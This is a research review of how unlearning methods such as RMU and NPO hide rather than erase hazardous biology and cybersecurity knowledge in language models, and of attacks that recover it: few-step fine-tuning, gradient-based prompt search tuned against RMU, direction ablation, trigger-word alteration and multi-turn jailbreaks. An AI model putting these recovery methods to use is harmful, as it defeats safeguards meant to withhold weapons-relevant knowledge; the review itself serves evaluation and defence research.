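To see why related text works, Hu and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times. They made the model unlearn the names until it never produced the pair. Then they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model became more likely to write "Mark" next, although these lists did not contain that name.

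The result depended on how strongly the model had linked the two names. Seventeen steps of relearning brought the pair back in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning lowers the probability of each token but leaves the associations between tokens in place.

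The kind of text also mattered, with related text restoring the pair much more often than unrelated text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, and lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it only 9% of the time.

Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU-unlearned model's multiple-choice answers, especially when they knew which layer RMU had edited, but they could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content. The 61.6% that Łucki and colleagues report for RMU is also a multiple-choice score, so it may overstate how much of that content a user could get the model to write.

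### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The broadest comparison is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model during each run, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

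- Two added an optimised disturbance to the embeddings or the activations.
- One pruned the 15% of weights that mattered least.
- Three fine-tuned the model, two of them on biology papers and one on Wikipedia text.

Every attack except fine-tuning had to find a single change that worked for all questions, which left little room to add answers to individual questions.

To pick the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated

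unlearning score = (biology points lost − general ability lost) / (original biology score − 25)

where general ability combines MMLU, a second multiple-choice test and MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers. RMU cost the model 44 points on biology and about 6 points of general ability, which gives (44 − 6) / 45, or 0.84. A perfect method would score 1.

The table shows how the best version of each method did on WMDP biology, with the most successful attack of each kind.

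| Method | What it does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random vector | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU trained against disturbed activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
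| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations at right angles to the originals | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so that hazardous answers get worse | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

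For RMU, the best prompt attack recovered 18% of the lost score and the best tampering attack recovered 70%. A tester who used only prompts would have missed most of the knowledge the model still held. RMU's score after tampering, 57%, was still the lowest of any method that left the model fluent. But on Zephyr, fine-tuning on ten examples nearly restored the score the model had before RMU. The base models and RMU settings both differed, so how easily fine-tuning reverses RMU seems to depend on such details.

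Che and colleagues did not test NPO, and the closest method they tested is again gradient difference. Prompts raised the unlearned model's score by only two points, but tampering recovered 93% of the score lost to unlearning. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, even though the model's MT-Bench score shows that it could barely write. NPO was designed to prevent this kind of collapse, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. But it shows that a badly damaged model can appear thoroughly unlearned under every prompt and still recover the knowledge after tampering.

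#### Sixteen steps or fewer

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. They say all their fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. Some of the scores under tampering may come from these longer runs.

In their most striking result, one step of training on 64 harmless biology papers from the retain set raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This result does not depend on which limit is right. Practice with biology text is unlikely to explain the gain, because the best tampering attack raised the original model's score by only one point.

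TAR, the tamper-resistant method, was the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs achieved much against it, but Che and colleagues give TAR little credit for this because the model was so damaged.

The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer who keeps the weights private can therefore use fine-tuning to get a conservative estimate of how much an unknown prompt might recover.

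### Why Wikipedia text failed in one study

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, first posted in January 2026) seems to contradict the claim that fine-tuning on unrelated text undoes unlearning. The paper repeats the attacks of Łucki and colleagues on new variants of RMU. Fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set or the retain set brought the knowledge back, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not.

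The two studies conflict partly because they label the same data differently. Łucki and colleagues call the retain set unrelated because it leaves out the hazardous topics, while Dang and colleagues call it "forget-relevant" because it is also biology, and reserve "forget-irrelevant" for Wikipedia. The 61.6% for RMU comes from the retain set, so the two studies agree on that point. They also used almost identical fine-tuning settings, so it is unlikely that Dang and colleagues simply trained too little.

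The models were different, though. Dang and colleagues attacked neither standard RMU nor NPO. Their main variant replaces RMU's forget loss with

forget loss = average of ‖**h** − (**h**₀ + *c***v**)‖²

where **h**₀ is the original activation and **v** is a direction that stands for something like truthfulness or refusal, or a random direction. Standard RMU tries to replace the whole activation with *c***u**. This variant keeps the activation and adds *c***v** to it, so even perfect training would leave all the information about the question in place.

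The failure of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text therefore cannot mean that the knowledge was gone. When Dang and colleagues removed the added direction from the random-vector version, its biology score rose from 26.8% to 62.8%, compared with 63.9% for the original Zephyr. They acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge.

A more likely reason is that Wikipedia was the retain set during unlearning. The retain loss had trained the model to keep its activations on Wikipedia text unchanged, and the attack used other articles from the same collection. The trigger *g* would then be close to 0 throughout the attacker's text, so fine-tuning would have nothing to correct.

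Another of their results supports this explanation. After unlearning biology and cybersecurity together, they fine-tuned the random-vector version on five cybersecurity examples from the forget set, and its biology score rose to 58.1%. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, but they could have set off the same disturbance, since unlearning had targeted both subjects.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that the form of the text is another factor. Papers in the biology retain set resemble those in the forget set more closely than Wikipedia articles do, in style as well as subject. This similarity may have contributed, but it does not easily explain why cybersecurity pages from GitHub worked.

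The choice of direction also made a large difference. After fine-tuning on five biology examples from the forget set, the random-vector version scored 59.0%, the refusal version 44.8% and the sentiment version 29.1%. The truthfulness version fell from 29.7% to 25.3%, and its MMLU score fell by more than seven points, so the attack mostly damaged that model. But direction ablation brought all four versions to between 62.5% and 63.8%. A tester who relied on fine-tuning with five examples would therefore have passed the sentiment and truthfulness versions, although both retained nearly all of the targeted knowledge.

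Łucki and colleagues attacked their NPO model with multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles, not with the articles themselves, and the model's retain set contained no Wikipedia text. The evidence here therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text would fail against NPO.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B recovered some knowledge removed by standard RMU after training on general instructions that did not contain the forgotten material. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could therefore unintentionally restore some of the hazardous knowledge.

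## Searching for prompts with access to gradients

The right prompt can bring back unlearned knowledge without any change to the model. Finding such a prompt may take white-box access, but anyone can then paste it into a chat window. The main studies of this attack disagree about whether it recovers more from RMU or NPO. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues recovered more from RMU, but a study from August 2026 used a similar attack and recovered far more from NPO.

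### How the search works

Researchers developed greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that Li and colleagues tried on RMU, to get round refusal training. Its target is typically the opening words of a compliant answer, and the search looks for a string of added tokens that lowers

*L* = −log π(target | prompt + string)

Nobody can try every string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of just ten tokens. Gradients narrow the search. A model represents each token at the start by a fixed vector, its embedding. If the attacker swaps a token with embedding **e** for one with embedding **e**′, then

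change in *L* ≈ (**e**′ − **e**) · ∂*L*/∂**e**

One backward pass through the model gives ∂*L*/∂**e** for every position in the string, which is enough to rank all the swaps. The approximation is only accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is too large a change for the ranking to be reliable. The attacker therefore runs the model on some of the top-ranked swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

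### Why the standard search fails against RMU

The ranking is only as accurate as the gradient. Once RMU's disturbance has begun, only the small error **ε** in the activations depends on the prompt, so the gradient mostly measures how a swap would change that error. A swap that prevented the disturbance would help far more, but the gradient is unlikely to identify it. The disturbance starts like a step function, which is flat on both sides of the step, so the slope there doesn't show where the step is.

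Reaching the target would not help much either. GCG relies on chat models' tendency to continue an answer they have begun. But the RMU model wrote gibberish even after the beginning of a correct answer, so Łucki and colleagues concluded that a straightforward use of GCG was bound to fail. Standard GCG also puts its string after the question, where it cannot change the activations at an earlier trigger word, because attention carries information only forwards.

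Li and colleagues' failed GCG runs are therefore weak evidence of what the model knew. Łucki and colleagues warn that any unlearning method based on noise can look robust under this attack. They point to the lesson from earlier security research that testers have to adapt an attack to the defence they are testing.

### Keeping the disturbance from starting

Their adapted version puts the string before the question, so that it can affect how the model processes everything after it. It also changes the search objective to favour strings that bring the unlearned model's activations close to those the original Zephyr produces on the same text. Against RMU, the objective gives more weight to the earliest tokens, because the disturbance persists once it has begun.

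Because the search requires the original model, it is more useful as a measurement than as a practical attack. Łucki and colleagues optimised each string on six biology questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not, then put the same string before all 1,273 questions in the benchmark. One string cannot contain that many answers, which largely addresses Feng and colleagues' concern that an optimised prompt might supply the missing knowledge.

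| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share | Recovered share with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% | 55% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% | 53% |

The attack recovered the most from RMU in both formats. NPO resisted the attack better than DPO without the chat template and slightly worse with it, so these results give little reason to think that NPO resists prompts better than refusal training does. On cybersecurity, the recovered shares were 51% for RMU, 43% for NPO and 35% for DPO, but the underlying gains were only three to eight points.

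Direction ablation restored all of the biology score lost to RMU, but the adapted search did not. This is not surprising, because an attacker who can edit activations can remove the disturbance directly, while one who can only change the prompt must prevent it by choosing tokens.

The outcome also depends heavily on which string the search finds. Łucki and colleagues report strings that worked only with the chat template or only without it. In the most extreme case, the score was 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it. The higher figure matches their reported result for RMU with the template. A tester who found only that string and tried it only without the template would have concluded that the attack failed.

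#### Correct letters and poor text

A string that restores the RMU model's test score does not necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to make the model write coherent and plausible answers, but these were often wrong and overconfident.

They examined this with 24 strings of varying success. With each string in the prompt, they had the RMU model continue the WMDP questions and measured the perplexity of its output under the original Zephyr. With the chat template, strings that gave higher accuracy also tended to produce more fluent text, but only up to an accuracy of about 40%. Beyond that, the most accurate strings did not produce the most fluent text, and strings that produced fluent text varied widely in accuracy.

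The 53.9% therefore shows that the model can still pick out many correct answers, but a user might get little from what it writes. Testers who count a jailbreak as successful whenever the model sounds willing and coherent will count many wrong answers as recovered knowledge, and may miss knowledge in a model whose text is unreadable.

#### Using activations to alter the question

Łucki and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses the model's activations but no gradients. They suspected that the RMU model's early layers react to particular words, so they broke those words up by inserting stray characters into the questions. Inserting the characters at regular intervals made no significant difference to the model's biology score.

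The search worked much better once it located where the disturbance began. It compared each token's activation at layer 7 with the direction that ablation removes, and altered the text only where the two were too similar. On the altered questions, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr's. The RMU model's perplexity on the original model's continuations fell from about 1,600 times the original model's own perplexity to about 16 times. The alterations may have made the questions harder for the original model too, so the small gap in accuracy does not mean that the RMU model got back to 64.4%, the original's accuracy on the unaltered questions.

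The altered questions also worked on other models. They raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B by up to 29% and extracted more knowledge from the NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr. An attacker may therefore be able to develop a prompt on an open model and use it on one whose activations they cannot read.

### The opposite order in WMDP++

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (first posted in August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) introduce WMDP++, which extends WMDP with prompt attacks and safe questions close to the hazardous topics. They ran the adapted GCG attack and two black-box attacks on five unlearning methods, taking the most probable letter as each model's answer. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on biology and 60.1% on MMLU, and Zephyr scored 65.9% and 58.7%.

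| Model | MMLU | Biology before | Best black-box attack | Adapted GCG | Recovered share (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 40.2% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 49.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.6% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% | 14% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 42.3% | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 65% |

The five methods have similar scores before any attack. Under GCG, RMU scored lowest on both models, and Diamant and colleagues describe the Llama result as robust erasure. The order was the same for cybersecurity, where NPO's score rose by four to six points and RMU's by less than two.

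The Llama result is weak evidence of erasure, because RMU lowered that model's MMLU score by 20 points and its score on high-school and college biology from 74.7% to 37.9%. A model this damaged can look robust without having lost the knowledge, though damage does not always prevent recovery. The NPO version of Zephyr lost 16 points on MMLU, and the attack still recovered 65% of its lost biology score.

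Zephyr is the more puzzling case. RMU lowered its MMLU score by only about one point, although it halved the model's accuracy on safe questions near the hazardous topics. More importantly, Łucki and colleagues raised this same published RMU model to 53.9%. The weights were identical, so the difference between 53.9% and 36.4% must come from the attack or the testing method.

One known difference is that Diamant and colleagues penalised unnatural text, which leaves the search fewer strings to choose from. Łucki and colleagues removed this penalty from the method they started from, because they did not need the strings to be readable. The penalty might matter more against RMU, where a string has to stop the model from reacting to particular words. Diamant and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the changes that Łucki and colleagues made specifically for RMU, such as giving the earliest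 tokens more weight.

Chance could explain much of the rest. The same string can give a score of 51.4% in one format and 31.2% in another, so a search that ends at 36.4% may just have found a poor string. The string found by GCG even lowered the biology score, from 45.6% to 41.4%, for a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO without the reference copy. Nobody has tested these explanations by repeating the attack with and without each change.

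Whatever caused the low score, RMU did not erase the knowledge from Zephyr, because direction ablation brought the same model's score back to 64.7%. Diamant and colleagues write that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it, and this model does not meet that standard.

The two studies' results agree much more closely for NPO than for RMU. The recovered shares for biology were 47%, 62% and 65% on three NPO models from three different groups, but ranged from 7% to 70% on RMU. This is probably because NPO has no switch-like disturbance to spoil the gradient, so the search works reasonably well even without special tuning. RMU's result depends much more on how well the attacker has dealt with the disturbance. A comparison that uses one version of GCG on both methods can therefore make RMU look more thorough than NPO when it only makes effective prompts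 harder to find.

### What prompts recover without white-box access

The two black-box attacks in WMDP++ recovered almost no knowledge from models unlearned with either method. One gives the model an invented conversation in which it has already agreed to answer anything, and the other, Crescendo, leads up to the question over several turns. Against NPO on Zephyr, the better attack reached 27.2%, compared with 51.7% for the gradient search.

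This contrast probably overstates how well the models resisted. Several models scored exactly 24.67% or 24.74% under these attacks, or when Diamant and colleagues put example questions first. Models would produce these repeated scores if they chose the same letter for nearly every question. The long prompts may have broken the models' ability to answer, which would make the attacks a poor test of their knowledge.

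A third black-box attack had the opposite fault. It used another language model to write the prompts, and that model sometimes included clues to the answers. Diamant and colleagues left out the attack's results.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested prompts that need no special access to the model. They put five solved questions from another subject before the test question, translated the question, replaced its technical terms or rewrote it as a poem. They report that such prompts can raise accuracy more than tenfold, but gains that large were on models unlearned with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. The largest gain, 1,750%, was in a Llama model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

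Scores can fall that low because Doshi and Cooper Stickland counted only what the model wrote, and an unlearned model often writes something other than a letter. For the published RMU version of Zephyr, the best prompt raised the biology score from 14.6% to 27.4% by getting the model to answer with a letter more often. The share of questions it answered this way roughly doubled, from about 37% to 78%, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 39.1% to 35.0%. No prompt recovered anything meaningful from the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

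They then fine-tuned the same two RMU models on general web text. Zephyr's biology score rose to 65.7% and Llama's to 72.0%, about the same as the original models' 66.3% and 71.0%. Someone who could train the model could therefore still recover the knowledge that none of the prompts had elicited.

In 2025, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* repeated many of these prompts and found that they barely changed RMU's scores. The fine-tuning result shows that this is not enough evidence for the study's claim that RMU is robust. The study did find a weakness in ELM, which trains a model to imitate ignorance. Putting unrelated Hindi text before the question raised an ELM model's score to 57.3%. In WMDP++, too, Crescendo recovered more from ELM on Zephyr than the gradient search did (54.1% against 49.3%). Recovering knowledge therefore does not always require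 white-box access, and a gradient search is not always the strongest prompt attack. Neither of these two earlier studies tested NPO.

Ordinary prompts seem to work much better on TOFU's fictitious authors. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all 200 authors, then made it unlearn two of them. A second language model wrote prompts for 40 questions about those two, using eight approaches such as role-play and appeals to authority, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply contained. The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning.

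Those rates probably overstate how much knowledge the attacks recovered. A person checked ten replies and found that the automatic judge had graded seven correctly. In two of the three errors, it had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues' example of a complete recovery is that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never read about him might well guess from his name. They did not run the attacks on a model trained without data on the two authors, so nobody can say how many of the successes were guesses.

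## Why RMU and NPO fail in different ways

White-box attacks can recover knowledge from both RMU and NPO models, but an attack that works well on one often works poorly on the other. The table gives the share of lost WMDP biology accuracy that Łucki and colleagues recovered from each version of Zephyr, with the refusal-trained DPO model as the baseline.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
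| Logit lens, best layer | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| Direction ablation | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Prompt search | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 retain-set examples | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

How the three unlearning methods rank depends on the attack. RMU looks the most thorough when tested only with the logit lens and the least thorough when tested only with direction ablation. Attacks on RMU recover anywhere from almost nothing to everything, while attacks on NPO recover between 26% and 66% until the attacker has a thousand examples.

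The ranking differs again in other studies. The prompt search by Diamant and colleagues recovered far more knowledge from NPO than from RMU, while direction ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered only slightly more from NPO in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*. A single attack therefore cannot show that one method is more robust, because its result mostly depends on how well the attack suits the way the method hides knowledge.

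### Triggers and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, provide the most direct evidence on how the methods hide knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they compared the neurons of unlearned models with the same neurons in the original models. They used public models that other groups had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material.

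A neuron in an MLP adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron *j* has activation *aⱼ* and output vector **d***ⱼ*, and unlearning changes the activation to *aⱼ*′ but leaves the vector roughly as it was, the stream changes by

sum over *j* of (*aⱼ*′ − *aⱼ*) **d***ⱼ*

A researcher can therefore look for the neurons whose activations changed most, see which texts activate them, and check what they make the model more likely to write.

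#### Ranking the answers by their text

Shone and Dunlap also scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each answer instead of the letters A to D. Infobae reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Some models had scored close to 25% on the usual test.

This shows that the letter test can badly understate what a model knows, but the ranking could overstate it. A model can pick out the answers to some WMDP questions without knowing the subject, and those are more likely to be among the questions the original model got right. It could therefore keep some of its ranking ability after losing the facts. The neuron experiments are better evidence because they measure the effect of changing the model.

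#### Two ways of hiding an answer

The methods with the best scores on the usual test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. According to Infobae, some neurons in these models fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. These neurons added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer.

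Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (the method trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks) seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text before unlearning. Unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times with TAR. The damage affected ordinary text as well as cybersecurity text.

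To check that the changed neurons were responsible for the lost answers, Shone and Dunlap restored some of them to their state before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of those answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery did not come simply from making the model slightly more like the original.

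The restored neurons are more likely to have been blocking the answers than storing them. For 15 of the 18 facts tested in the companion study, deleting the fact meant removing between 44 and 273 neurons. If a single fact depends on that many, a few dozen restored neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to many different questions.

#### Where RMU belongs

Both news accounts list the same four methods as suppressing answers late, and RMU is not one of them. Neither account names it among the triggers either, but evidence from Zephyr puts it there. The RMU model's activations at layer 7 change abruptly at a word such as "virulence", and removing one direction restores the biology score.

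Shone and Dunlap's sample also included CUT, the method from which Li and colleagues developed RMU. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction. 凤凰网 reports that removing this direction from models unlearned with CUT and another method, K-FADE, raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Before that removal, even the text-based ranking would have suggested that these models had lost most of the answers. A trigger that disrupts the whole calculation can spoil any test based only on the model's output. The nine models that failed to rank most answers correctly may therefore have kept more knowledge than their rankings indicate.

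### Why NPO gives way gradually

The two mechanisms explain much of the first table. An attacker can remove RMU's early, shared disturbance for nearly all the questions at once, but until then the logit lens recovers almost nothing.

Late suppression, by contrast, would fail gradually under attack. In a simplified picture, the middle layers give the correct answer a lead of *m* logits over its closest rival, and the last layers subtract *k* from that lead. The model answers correctly only if *m* is greater than *k*. If *k* = 5 and the leads on three questions are 4, 3 and 1, the model gets all three wrong. An attack that halves *k* to 2.5 recovers the first two answers but not the third. A partial attack therefore recovers the answers with the largest leads, and a stronger one recovers more.

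This may also explain why attacks on NPO do more damage. If the suppressing neurons are active on all text, they probably did something useful before unlearning. Ablation and pruning remove some of that function, while fine-tuning, which recovered the most from NPO, can reduce the neurons' activity without eliminating it.

#### Evidence from five languages

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also finds that unlearning mostly changes activations in the later layers, which turn the model's intermediate result into words of a particular language. It taught two models about TOFU's invented authors in one of five languages, made them unlearn two of those authors, and compared the activations before and after. In the early and middle layers, the same question in different languages still produced similar activations after unlearning.

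Adding a single steering direction while the models ran recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. These results are mainly for DPO, which trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The study tested NPO and gradient ascent as additional checks. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim that methods based on output probabilities act late than for the claim that NPO does so on hazardous biology.

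The language of the unlearning data also mattered. The study used another model to judge whether each answer matched the true one in meaning. Qwen scored 93 on English questions about authors it had learned in English. Unlearning them in English lowered that score by 90 points, compared with 7 in Chinese and 17 in German.

The small transfer between languages is weaker evidence of late suppression than the comparison of activations. If unlearning removed facts from a store that all languages share, one would expect unlearning in Chinese and German to work better than it did. But the model scored only 14 on the Chinese questions and 11 on the German ones before any unlearning. It could hardly express the facts in those languages, so unlearning had few correct answers to make less likely.

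#### Results that do not fit

After NPO on Zephyr, the logit lens recovered 26% of the answers from earlier layers, and only 7% with the chat template. It should have recovered most of them if NPO simply suppressed finished answers in the last layers. Refusal training looks much more like late suppression, since the logit lens recovered 56%.

The way Łucki and colleagues trained their NPO model may explain part of the gap. They penalised answers that began with the correct letter, and they applied the lens to the letters. The model may have kept the answer but lost the ability to match it to a letter. If so, the lens would miss the answer, but ranking the options by their full text would reveal it. Nobody has tried that ranking on this model.

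Two other results suggest that NPO also changes earlier layers. When Łucki and colleagues ablated single layers of the NPO model, ablating layer 15, near the middle of the network, worked best of the five they tried. Diamant and colleagues searched for prompts that brought activations at layers 5, 6 and 7 closer to the original model's, and recovered 65% of the biology score that Zephyr had lost through NPO. If NPO had not changed those layers, bringing their activations closer to the original should not have helped so much, although a prompt found this way could also work for some other reason.

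Late suppression is probably a fair description of the NPO models in Shone and Dunlap's sample, but only a partial one of the NPO version of Zephyr. NPO's loss does not specify where in the network the change should happen, so training with different data and settings may well suppress the same knowledge in different places.

### Does NPO unlearn more deeply?

Łucki and colleagues argue that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it is consistently more robust than DPO or RMU. They suggest that gradient ascent, from which NPO derives, might be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights. They also conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, which is compatible with their view of NPO only if its advantage is a matter of degree.

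NPO resisted better in most of the biology tests, but not consistently. RMU resisted the logit lens better than NPO did, and with the chat template, the prompt search recovered slightly more from NPO than from DPO. NPO's lead over DPO under direction ablation also shrinks if the attacker uses Wikipedia text for the contrast.

#### Correcting for general damage

Some of that resistance could come from damage to the model. If unlearning has made the model worse at answering questions in general, an attack that removes all the suppression still cannot restore biology scores to their original level.

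A rough correction assumes that general damage reduces biology and MMLU scores in the same proportion, counting only the points above the 25% expected from guessing. The original Zephyr was 39.4 points above guessing on biology and 33.1 points above it on MMLU. The best biology score that one could expect from a damaged model is then

ceiling = 25 + 39.4 × (MMLU after attack − 25) / 33.1

After direction ablation, the NPO model scored 45.6% on MMLU, so its ceiling on biology is about 49.5%. The attack raised its biology score from 29.5% to 45.1%. This gain of 15.6 points is 78% of the possible 20, compared with 45% before the correction. The next table applies the same formula to the three attacks for which Łucki and colleagues report post-attack MMLU scores.

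| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction ablation, uncorrected | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Direction ablation, corrected | 104% | 78% | 99% |
| Five forget-set examples, uncorrected | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Five forget-set examples, corrected | 95% | 61% | 104% |
| Pruning, uncorrected | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Pruning, corrected | 74% | 43% | 82% |

The assumption is crude, and figures a little above 100% show its margin of error, but it suggests that damage explains much of NPO's apparent resistance to direction ablation. Damage does not explain NPO's advantage over DPO, so NPO seems to have some other effect that refusal training lacks. The DPO model was even more damaged (49.7% on MMLU before any attack, against 52.1% for NPO), yet all three tests recovered more knowledge from it. Question format can't easily explain the gap either, because both models were trained on the same set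 of generated questions.

#### What a thousand examples recover

However NPO works, it does not remove the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples restored the NPO model's biology score completely, so the smaller attacks that recovered only part of the score were too weak to recover the rest. The five-example run also raised the model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 53.3%, so fine-tuning can repair some general damage while it brings back the hazardous knowledge.

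The evidence is mixed for facts that a model learned through fine-tuning, but for pretrained knowledge such as hazardous biology, "harder to uncover with a small attack" describes the results better than "deep unlearning". That added difficulty gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights, since a thousand harmless questions are easy to obtain.

### Collateral damage

RMU looks like the gentler method in Łucki and colleagues' tests, but the cost of both varies widely between studies.

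| Model and study | MMLU before | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues | 58.7% | 57.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues | 60.1% | 40.2% | 49.0% |

The two good results for RMU come from one model that Li and colleagues tuned and published themselves. Results are much worse in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which starts from a model with nearly the same original scores as Zephyr. There, unlearning biology lowered MMLU from 57.7% to 23.0% with RMU and to 23.3% with NPO, both worse than guessing.

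Those runs had probably broken the models. After unlearning cybersecurity, the RMU model and a model trained with gradient ascent scored the same on all three tests in the comparison (26.57%, 22.95% and 26.33%). Two different methods would be unlikely to match exactly unless both models chose the same letter for every question. The study used default settings for NPO and the original protocol for RMU, so following a published procedure does not guarantee a working model.

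RMU doesn't always harm a new model this much. When Che and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, general ability fell by about six points. Still, RMU's small drop on Zephyr reflects careful tuning as much as the method itself, and NPO's larger drop may also reflect tuning as much as method. Łucki and colleagues describe the damage as a feature of their current implementation.

#### Damage near the target

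RMU does most of its damage near the topics it targets. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, it roughly halved Zephyr's accuracy on safe questions related to the hazardous topics and Llama-3-8B's accuracy in ordinary biology. A trigger would produce this pattern, because words such as "virus" and "pathogen" appear in questions about vaccines as well as weapons.

The two kinds of damage affect a developer's users differently. Someone who uses the RMU model to write code might never notice a change, while a nursing student could find it useless. NPO's damage is spread more widely, so more users would notice a loss, but it would be smaller.

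Damage to a model's general behaviour also distorts comparisons of robustness. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the RMU model recovered much more after fine-tuning than models whose general behaviour had collapsed, partly because it still worked well enough for an attacker to extract information from it.

#### Why removing one subject harms others

Shone and Dunlap's companion study suggests why some damage may be hard to avoid. 凤凰网 describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, pushing the model towards the word "John" in both cases. Deleting that neuron to remove a fact about hacking would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

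When the study also interfered with the neurons that help one model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had lost access to the fact but kept enough related knowledge to choose another famous Latin American writer. If unlearning damaged the support for an answer in this way, a plausible alternative should overtake it. But in most of the 23 unlearned models, the correct answer usually still ranked first.

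### Why low test scores favour triggers

According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap also argue that a method which really erased the hazardous information might do badly on current tests. WMDP's forget set for cybersecurity cannot contain every fact needed to answer the benchmark's questions. A method that erased exactly what the forget set taught would leave many of the other facts in place, so the model would still score well above 25%.

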